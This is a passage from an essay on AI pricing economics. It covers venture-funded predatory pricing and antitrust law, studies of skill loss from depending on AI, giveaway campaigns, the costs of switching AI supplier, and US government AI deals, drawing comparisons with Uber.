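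One objection is that investors should learn from such losses and stop buying the shares. Wansley and Weinstein reply that a small chance of a monopoly can be worth paying for. A 5% chance of owning a company worth $500 billion, for example, is worth $25 billion. A second objection is that Uber needed low fares to attract passengers and drivers at the same time, and had no plan to destroy anyone. They answer that Uber kept its subsidies long after it had enough of both, and aimed them at Lyft by creating fake Lyft accounts and offering bonuses to drivers who also worked for Lyft. They accept a third objection, that other kinds of investor could pay for predation too, but think venture capitalists are unusually willing to risk large losses.

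The Uber case is good evidence that early investors can profit from subsidies the company has not recouped, but weaker evidence that customers end up worse off. Lyft survived, and although fares later rose, Wansley and Weinstein concede that it is unclear whether any passengers have paid more than a competitive price.

The theory fits AI companies less well. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised huge sums from investors who hope to sell their shares for more. But Uber subsidized the rides it sold, whereas most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid usage earns more than it costs to serve. Anthropic's gross margin is already high, so investors can buy its shares without believing that it will drive out its rivals and then raise prices above its serving costs. OpenAI's free service fits the theory better, although advertising could eventually pay for it.

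Venture predation also implies that subsidies should shrink as a company prepares to go public, because it has to publish its losses. The scooter company Bird used this reasoning in 2018 when it told investors that Uber and Lyft would not subsidize their own scooters. May Habib, head of the AI company Writer, told Axios in March 2026 that the big AI companies would go public and raise prices "because they have to". The opposite happened that summer, at least for API prices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering cuts before its and Anthropic's expected listings. By August OpenAI had announced an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model.

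### What the law forbids

Two American laws cover predatory pricing. The Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by anticompetitive means, and the Robinson-Patman Act forbids some price differences that harm competition. Plaintiffs used to win predatory pricing cases often. In 1967 the Supreme Court sided with Utah Pie, a local maker of frozen pies, against three national companies that had cut their prices in Salt Lake City, even though Utah Pie's sales had grown during the price war.

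Courts became much stricter with plaintiffs in predatory pricing cases after 1975, when the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed comparing a company's price with its average variable cost, which is the costs that change with output divided by the number of units produced. Wansley and Weinstein report that plaintiffs' success rate fell from a high of 78% to 8% over the next seven years. In 1986 the Supreme Court described predatory pricing schemes as "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

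The current test comes from Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson, a 1993 Supreme Court case about cigarettes. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its cost and had a reasonable prospect, or a dangerous probability, of recoupment. Recoupment means earning back the early losses by later charging prices above the competitive level. The Court reasoned that without recoupment, low prices leave customers better off overall.

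Startups rarely lose under this test. They often sell in new markets, where a large share can disappear quickly, so lasting market power is hard to prove. They can defend a low price as an introductory offer or a way to build a network. Recoupment may also be many years away when the case reaches court. By then, the early investors may have sold their shares.

The rulings in two lawsuits against Uber depended on recoupment. In 2020, a competitor called Sidecar argued that Lyft might be unable to take Uber's customers even if Uber charged more, because Uber's larger network gave passengers and drivers better matches. The judge found this plausible enough for the case to continue, which requires much less than proving it at trial. Flywheel, another ride-hailing company, lost in 2021 because it had not explained why Lyft couldn't keep Uber's prices down.

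Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to abolish the recoupment requirement. Failing that, they would let a jury infer that recoupment was likely if investors kept funding the losses. This would make it easier to sue companies like Uber. But investors can also back a loss-making company because they expect costs to fall or the market to grow, so courts would still need other evidence that the plan was to remove rivals.

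European law is stricter in that regulators don't have to prove that the company could recoup its losses, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in France Télécom v Commission in 2009. The Court had set out its cost tests in 1991 in AKZO v Commission, a case about a large Dutch chemical company that had undercut a small British rival. It held that a dominant company's prices are presumed abusive if they are below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

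The invented company in the first section charges $20 a month. Serving each subscriber costs it $12, and all its running costs come to $26 per subscriber. An American court that looked only at the cost of serving customers would find the $20 price lawful. In the EU, a price between those two measures of cost would be unlawful only if the company were dominant and planned to eliminate a rival. A $10 price would be below cost under both American and EU law, but an American plaintiff would still have to prove recoupment.

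China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from selling below cost without a valid reason. The country's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, also forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. That rule deals with price wars in which the platform makes the merchants pay for the discounts, and doesn't cover an AI developer that chooses a low price for its own model.

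### Could an AI company recover its losses?

Ordinary API sales would probably pass the American test at the first step, since OpenAI and Anthropic appear to charge well above the cost of serving the tokens. Flat-rate plans are harder to judge because the fee covers the cost of serving light users but not the heaviest ones. A court would probably compare the fee with the average cost of serving a subscriber.

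Free access is more clearly below cost, though advertising revenue also counts. Wansley and Weinstein explain that a business serving two groups, such as users and advertisers, prices below cost only if the two groups' combined payments don't cover its costs. Advertising revenue of about $5 per user would have covered the computing for OpenAI's free users in 2025. The $1 price for US federal agencies is a stronger example, because no advertiser makes up the difference. OpenAI could still defend it as an introductory offer limited to one year.

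The choice of cost measure could change whether a price counts as below cost. American courts usually look at incremental cost, the extra cost of supplying the product. Over a short period, this leaves out research that a company has already paid for. Some economists prefer a long-run version that includes the cost of developing the product. GPT-5 might count as sold below cost on that measure, because the gross profit it made while it was OpenAI's leading model fell well short of the research spending that preceded it.

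Recoupment would be much harder to prove, partly because several AI companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the developer of such a model went bankrupt, other companies could still host it and sell access. A dominant company that raised its prices would then lose customers to those hosts, at least for tasks the open model does well enough.

Well-funded rivals are another obstacle. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits and Anthropic has large cash reserves, so neither is likely to run out of money because OpenAI offers a cheap subscription. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) add that AI competition changes quickly because companies keep releasing better models and skilled staff can take their knowledge elsewhere.

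The price cuts of 2026 suggest that these rivals hold prices down. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes businesses moving to cheaper Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI made its 80% cut, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, then its most capable model. OpenAI spent $4.3 billion on free users in 2025. To recover that in one year, it would have had to charge its paying customers about a third more than the competitive price without losing any of them.

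Recoupment could become easier if open-weight models fell far behind, because they would no longer limit prices for the hardest tasks. Fewer companies might also be able to afford the computing power for leading models, and the two or three that remained might all raise their prices without any formal agreement. Wansley and Weinstein think Uber's investors could reasonably have hoped for something similar with Lyft. For now, a plaintiff would have to explain why companies in a price war will soon be able to charge more than a competitive price.

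An AI company can still lawfully raise prices for customers who would find it hard to leave. In the two-period example, the company raises its price from $18 to $42 without having driven out its rival, and it only breaks even. The law also doesn't compensate people who made long-term plans around a temporary price. Wansley and Weinstein describe a taxi driver who buys a car to work for Uber without realizing that investors are paying part of the wage. When the subsidy ends, the driver can no longer afford the car.

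## How cheap access makes people depend on AI

People who build their skills, jobs or habits around cheap AI can end up making long-term commitments because of a temporary price, like the taxi driver who bought a car to work for Uber. In several experiments, people who learned something with AI's help did worse once it was taken away than people who never had it. The evidence on experienced workers is mixed. Much of this dependence would probably develop even without subsidies, because most people's AI use costs little to provide.

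The loss a dependent person would suffer without AI has two parts. Suppose an insurance clerk would handle 10 claims a day if she had never used AI (N) and handles 15 with it (W). The AI disappears, and she now manages only 8 (A). Her loss is:

W − A = (W − N) + (N − A) = 5 + 2 = 7 claims a day

Losing the 5, which is the benefit of the tool, only puts her back where she would have been without it. The 2 is damage, because she is now worse at the job than if she had never used AI. Measuring the damage requires a control group, especially for learners, who would have improved without AI.

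### Routes to dependence

Skills can fade without use. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and points out that each decision to leave a task to AI may be reasonable even though the decisions together erode the skill. Beginners may never acquire the skill, which is harder to notice because they have no earlier performance to compare with.

Employers can also reorganize work around AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, describes a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants in which those with AI performed better at data-science tasks. A firm that permanently gives its consultants such work will need AI to get it done, even if they have lost none of their own skills.

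Dependence develops more slowly when AI replaces new hires. If a law firm spends five years using AI instead of taking on trainees, it can't quickly go back, because nobody has trained the lawyers it would need. Some people also become emotionally attached to a chatbot they confide in, and some have protested when a company withdrew a model they were used to.

A low price can contribute to all of these, since people use a cheap tool more often and for less important tasks. The experiments mostly test individual skill over minutes or months, so they can't show what years of reduced hiring would do.

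### Learners who lose the help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. It took place over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version designed to give hints, and a control group with textbooks and notes.

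Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on a later test without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and matched the control group on the test. The harm therefore came from how the ordinary chatbot helped, and a different design largely prevented it.

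*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group solved 74%.

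That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, instead excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

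How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had it:

| Group in the second experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. But the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, so a difference in initial ability is a less likely explanation. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for an existing skill to fade, so the people who asked for answers had probably just practised less.

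Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied people learning to use an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code. According to *Brainrot*, those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, especially if they used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly more efficient. Liu and colleagues list this among the studies with small samples, so the pattern is more informative than the exact size of the effect.

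Some experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants diagnosed a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished. Liu and colleagues set new problems, so AI may help people understand a problem they have just worked on without teaching them to solve new ones.

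### Experienced workers who lose it

Skilled workers already know how to do the job, so any loss of skill has to come from lack of practice. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Four Polish centers began using AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

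If lack of practice caused that fall, the harm is serious, because missed adenomas can develop into fatal cancers. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticisms: the patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas found per examination did not significantly decline.

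Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then removed the AI on purpose in a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, and afterwards were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than at the start.

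This counts against the Polish result, but not decisively. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. AI may even be good training for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it, although the study covered only six doctors.

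A much larger test came when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France. They reported that software releases by users in Italy who listed an employer or other organization fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. Only 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

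Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison, and covers four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output overall. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users seem to have got less routine work done. Their daily chance of closing an issue, such as a reported bug, fell by 0.8 percentage points from about 2%, although the evidence for this is weak.

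Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot and other chatbots during the ban, or get around it with a virtual private network, so the result doesn't show that they could do without AI in 2023. ChatGPT was also only four months old. The less experienced users may have gained because they stopped getting wrong answers they couldn't recognize, which would be less of a problem with today's models. A ban now would interrupt agents that do whole tasks, and the effect could be far larger.

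### Whether the price matters

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem et al., 2026) tested the effect of price directly. In the experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. Each correct solution earned a point, worth 15 cents in the first two phases. In the middle phase, one group had no help. People in the other two could pay a simulated assistant to reveal the position of one object, at a price of 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other.

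| Price of each request | Average requests | Time per puzzle afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents | 6.7 | 112 seconds |
| 2.7 cents | 3.3 | 87 seconds |
| No help available | 0 | 92 seconds |

People who paid the lower price asked the AI for help twice as often and were slower once they lost access to it, though no less accurate. The difference in speed is fairly reliable, but the difference in requests could be chance in a sample this small. Once the researchers accounted for the time people spent reasoning alone, the number of requests didn't predict how much they improved. A higher price may therefore protect skills by making people try the problem first.

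By that reasoning, an AI company's pricing structure may matter as much as the price. Flat-rate subscribers have little reason to limit their use. Employees have even less when their employer pays, and they are the ones who lose skills by relying on AI.

However, the effect of a low price differs from the effect of a subsidy. OpenAI spent only about 40 cents a month on computing for each free user in 2025. Someone who relies on ChatGPT every day would be very unlikely to give it up to save 40 cents. Casual users might, if only to avoid entering their card details, but they depend on it least.

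Subsidies matter more for the heaviest subscribers, who may cost a supplier many times their monthly fee. A programmer who has built a business on agents running all day might never have started if the fee had been high enough to cover that cost.

### Who stays after a giveaway

Giveaways show whether people keep using AI after a subsidy ends, but some of those who stay would have paid anyway. Suppose 100 people take a free year and 20 pay afterwards. If 12 of them would have subscribed without the offer, only eight became customers because of it. To measure this effect, a company would have to withhold the offer from a randomly chosen group and count how many people in that group subscribed. The giveaways in China and India were open to the public and had no comparison group.

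Chinese companies spent more than $1.1 billion promoting their chatbots around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026). Alibaba gave away milk tea to people who ordered it through its chatbot, Qwen. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, got his tea and went back to Doubao, a rival chatbot from ByteDance.

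Many others seem to have done the same. Qwen had under 10 million daily users in early February, 73.5 million on February 7, and 22 million by February 21, according to figures from Pan and Goh and Michigan Public. Alibaba's budget of 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) therefore bought at most around 12 to 15 million lasting daily users, at roughly $30 to $35 each. Some of those may have been waiting to spend coupons, which Alibaba repeatedly extended, eventually to March 3, according to Morgan Stanley's analysis in Longport's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review*. Tencent's Yuanbao lost nearly all the users it had gained, while Doubao ended up with more users than before.

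These campaigns are a poor test of whether cheap AI creates dependence, because they paid people to try chatbots and lasted only a few weeks. Giveaways in India gave people a year to form habits. From July 2025, the telecoms company Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service worth about $200 a year. CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that monthly users in India rose from at most 2.6 million before the offer to 22 million during it. In July 2026, six months after the offer closed to new customers, Perplexity still had about 14 million monthly users there.

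Most of those 14 million may still have been using the service for free, since anyone who joined in January 2026 had until January 2027. Revenue is more informative, and Perplexity's income from Indian app users was about 60% higher after the offer closed than while it was open. Sacra sees this as an early sign that people are converting to paid plans, but notes that the figures include automatic renewals, so some payers may have forgotten to cancel. The increase may also overstate the offer's effect, because Airtel customers who would have bought a subscription could get one free while the offer was open, which could have lowered revenue in that period.

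According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go in India on November 4, 2025. The subscription then renews at 399 rupees a month, a little under $5, unless the user cancels. The first free years ended only in November 2026, too recently to show how many people will keep paying. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month. The offer reportedly appeared after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI evidently didn't expect these customers to stay regardless of price.

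### When dependence is harmful

One objection is that people depend on every useful technology, and few would give up electricity because a power cut is unpleasant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* applies a version of this objection to deskilling. It argues that people working with AI are often more capable, that the field evidence that they become less capable without it is thin, and that research on earlier technologies mostly points against deskilling. This argument is fair for experienced workers, but the experiments by Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence of harm to learners.

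The insurance clerk can benefit from AI even if she comes to depend on it. Compared with before she used AI, she handles five more claims on each day she has it and two fewer on each day she doesn't, so she handles more claims overall as long as AI is available on more than two days in seven.

The calculation changes if the days without AI matter more. A doctor may need to work unaided in an emergency, or to notice when the AI has missed something, and a patient could die if the doctor's skill has faded. The calculation also changes for students, because solving extra practice problems with AI is worth nothing unless they learn from them.

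Dependence can also let a supplier charge more. Before the clerk's skills faded, her employer would have paid up to the value of five extra claims a day for AI. Now it would pay up to the value of seven, because it would lose seven claims a day without AI. A supplier could charge that higher price only if the employer couldn't get similar AI from someone else.

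## How hard it is to change AI supplier

Most consumers and most developers who pay by the token can easily move to another AI supplier. Large organizations take longer, even when their contracts let them leave at short notice, because they have to approve a new supplier, reconnect their software and retrain staff.

Whether a switching cost keeps a customer in place depends on how much they would gain by leaving. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models, which only their developers can distribute, and $0.23 for open-weight models. Suppose moving from a closed model to an open-weight one would cost a company $20,000 in staff time. A company that uses 1 billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month and recover the cost in about a year, while one that uses 100 billion would recover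 it in less than four days.

### What makes moving costly

Chatbots store past conversations and facts about their users, so someone who moves to a rival has to explain their job, preferences and half-finished projects again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people who have confided in a chatbot also suffer a psychological loss when they leave it. It predicts that stored memory will help leading companies keep their users, but less so if people can take their data with them.

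People can already move some of this memory by asking the old chatbot to write out what it has stored about them and pasting the text into the new one. Memory-import tools make this easier by taking such a summary, or a file of past chats, and saving the useful parts in the new chatbot. A summary can cover someone's job and writing style but loses most of the detail in old conversations. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that downloading personal data is cumbersome and that most people may not bother, but argues that these barriers are temporary.

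Companies also have to redo their prompts, because instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another. Taboga adds that companies tune their internal tests to a particular model's behavior. They may have to fix the tests before using them to compare suppliers.

Agents take more work to replace. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code needs permission to read files, passwords for other systems and a place in the company's process for testing and releasing software. Many suppliers support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, so a company can often keep the connections it has built. But it still has to set up passwords and access rules for the new agent.

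Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, such as thousands of past insurance decisions. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can't take the tuned model to another supplier, though they can use the same examples to train a different one. With an open-weight model, they can keep the tuned version and change only the company that hosts it.

Banks, hospitals and government bodies have to check a supplier's security and data handling before their staff can use its product. They also want a company they can hold legally responsible if something goes wrong. An organization that has approved only one supplier can't switch quickly when its price rises, but it can avoid most of the delay by approving a second one in advance.

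Bundling makes a rival look more expensive. A company whose office software already includes an AI assistant saves nothing by ignoring it, so a rival that charges $20 a month has to be worth $20 a month more. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that customers also adapt their data, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products. If those products include cloud storage, customers may also have to pay exit fees when they leave.

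A contract that commits a customer to a minimum amount of spending discourages it from changing supplier. Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million on AI in a year and has spent half of it. It owes the other $500,000 even if it moves its work elsewhere, so a rival would have to do the rest of the year's work for free just to match the current supplier. This obligation ends with the contract, but custom software can make leaving expensive for much longer.

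### Consumers

Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's churn, the share of subscribers who cancel within a year, at 41%. Some of them probably went back to the free version of ChatGPT or stopped using AI, so the share who moved to a rival is probably lower. But a company hoping to recover an early discount through later fees loses those fees whenever a subscriber cancels, whether or not they move to a rival.

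ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in 12 months, according to Rolfes. But its weekly users rose from 400 million to 920 million in the year to February 2026, so rivals probably gained more from new users and people who use several chatbots than from people leaving ChatGPT. Most chatbots have a free version, so people can try a rival before they cancel anything.

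A company that charged much more than its rivals for a similar chatbot would therefore probably lose many of its subscribers. People with years of personal conversations in one chatbot are the most likely to stay. Heavy users of flat-rate plans may also stay, but because they are getting a good deal. A programmer who gets thousands of dollars' worth of tokens from a $200 plan would have much less reason to stay if the supplier cut the allowance.

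### Developers

Much of the evidence on developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes programs' requests to models from many suppliers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps there commonly use several models at once. Such apps can easily shift work from one model to another. Fradkin also found that new models gain users quickly, with adoption settling within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others take users from competitors. Developers evidently don't see all models as interchangeable, which gives suppliers some power over prices.

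In mid-2025 developers were still paying much more for closed models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 in which closed models processed about 80% of tokens, although open models performed about 90% as well. Closed models cost about eight times as much at the average prices above (Taboga says six times). He attributes the premium partly to customers avoiding the cost of migration. But OpenRouter's customers can change models with little technical effort, so they probably pay the premium more for quality and trust. A small difference in average performance can matter a lot if the cheaper model fails on the hardest tasks.

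Taboga's later figures show a rapid change. They cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from the four companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

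Usage of these models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, so developers didn't abandon them, but about 83% of the growth in weekly tokens went to other models. This is good evidence that existing suppliers can't count on getting a developer's next project, and weaker evidence that developers move projects they have already built. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching, so they probably switch more readily than developers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

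Some developers do move existing work to a new supplier. The startup Lindy, which sells AI assistants, reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Savings that large could justify even an expensive migration.

Switching supplier in the middle of a long task costs extra because the developer loses the low price for stored text. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had stored a task's 200,000-token history with a Qwen model that had not. Sending the history to Qwen cost about 26 times as much as continuing with DeepSeek. Sending it to DeepSeek afresh would have cost about 47 times as much, so the extra cost came from losing the stored text, not from Qwen's prices.

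The developer pays this extra cost once per move, because the new supplier then stores the text too. At Fable 5.2's API price, sending 200,000 tokens costs only $1.60. This cost could discourage a developer from switching back and forth between suppliers during a task, but not from leaving for good.

Suppliers will find it hard to lock in developers whose programs make simple API requests. Developers who have built their work around one company's agent have more to redo if they switch. Better coding agents should reduce the work of switching, since they are good at rewriting and testing connections.

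### Market concentration

Customers can leave more easily when several suppliers offer good alternatives. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four companies of equal size score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Because the shares are squared, large companies account for most of the score.

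Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the market concentration index for AI inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, which reduced its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156. Its contribution fell by more than the whole index did because rivals' growth raised the index slightly. DeepSeek's share, for example, rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

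The exact figures are uncertain because Du's sources don't include sales volumes, and Du had to estimate market shares from proxies. The sources were OpenRouter's prices for 318 models on March 28, 2026, records of 3,237 models from the research group Epoch AI, and 62 historical price records. Du calls the market only "moderately concentrated" because the index is below 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so by their standard the market would still be highly concentrated.

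The index can also fall without any customers switching. Suppose a market has 100 customers, 65 of them with OpenAI, and grows to 1,000. If all 65 stay and OpenAI wins 275 of the 900 new customers, its share falls to 34%. The lower index shows that customers have more alternatives than in 2023, but it doesn't measure how many existing customers have switched.

### Large organizations

Many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending they can't cancel. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its second-quarter revenue. Anthropic would have little reason to offer these discounts if it thought its customers were already locked in.

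Businesses drop their AI supplier less often than consumers do. Rolfes reports that 88% of OpenAI's enterprise customers remain after a year, compared with 59% of consumer subscribers if their annual churn is 41%. At those rates, about 68% of the businesses and 21% of the subscribers would remain after three years. High retention may reflect satisfaction as well as switching costs, and a business can keep its contract while sending most of its work to other suppliers.

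OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. These figures draw on research by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Rolfes interpolated the 2026 shares. New spending, rather than switching, could explain part of the change. Even so, OpenAI's early lead didn't secure it most of the later business.

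### The $1 government deals

US federal agencies have already seen a year of nearly free AI access end. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the government, reached deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) lists Anthropic's price as $1 per agency, but FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) gives it as $1 per user.

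| Supplier | Introductory price | End date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | Half-price tokens until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | October 31, 2026, after an extension | 40% off tokens |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027, after two extensions | None announced |

The replacement deals don't require agencies to spend a minimum amount. OpenAI also dropped its monthly fee of $15 per user, as Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. If serving a token costs about a quarter of its API price, both suppliers' discounted prices are now above the cost of serving the agencies.

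Agencies could still face a steep increase in costs. At a 40% discount, the Fable 5.2 job that normally costs $6 would cost $3.60. An agency with 1,000 employees who each ran one a week would pay about $187,000 a year. FedScoop notes that agencies were already dealing with their dependence on promotional prices, and that paying by usage makes their costs harder to predict.

GSA says AI deals have saved the government $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. Token Runner points out that GSA calculated the savings against list prices and that nobody has audited the figure. Agencies would probably have bought much less at full price. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares the deals with the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warns that those upgrades came at a cost.

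The clearest evidence on whether agencies could change supplier comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, HHS announced that it would pay Anthropic to extend its access temporarily, without inviting other bids (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

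Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. She questioned the claim that only Claude could provide such general services and summed up the department's reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". Price can't explain the choice, because Google was still offering Gemini for 47 cents per agency, in a deal then due to end on November 15. HHS may also have thought Claude was better.

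HHS has also shown that it can move a tool to another supplier. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. HHS plans to choose its long-term AI suppliers through an open competition.

A large organization can probably change AI supplier if it has several months to choose a replacement, approve it and move its work. It is much less able to do so in the last few weeks of a cheap deal. A supplier that raises its price at short notice can therefore expect many large customers to pay more for a while, even if they later leave.

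## What happened to ride-hailing when the subsidies ended

Uber and Lyft passengers pay much more than they did in 2019, and drivers have received only part of the increase. Uber stopped losing money over the same period, but inflation, the pandemic and new pricing software also affected fares, and most studies can't separate these causes. The clearest evidence comes from Singapore, where passengers were paying 10 to 15% more within four months after Uber sold its business there to its rival Grab.

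### From losses to profits

Uber lost more than $30 billion before its first profitable year, 2023, according to Faster Than Normal's profile of the company, *The $30 Billion Hole*. The losses came partly from cheap rides, but also from a driverless-car division, which Uber later sold, and from price wars in China and Southeast Asia, which it abandoned in return for shares in its rivals.

*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) followed Uber's standard service in 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017. Base fares fell over the period, with sharp cuts in January 2015 and January 2016. Waiting times fell substantially by early 2015 and then stayed about the same. Investors didn't pay for all of this, because drivers came to spend more of each hour with a passenger and could earn the same hourly amount at a lower fare.

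Uber reduced its losses partly by raising its take rate, the share of each fare that it keeps. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by the workers' rights campaign group NELP, describes an early increase to 20% and another to 25% in 2014. Uber made a bigger change in 2022, when it stopped basing drivers' pay on time and distance alone in several major US cities and began using an algorithm with undisclosed factors, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

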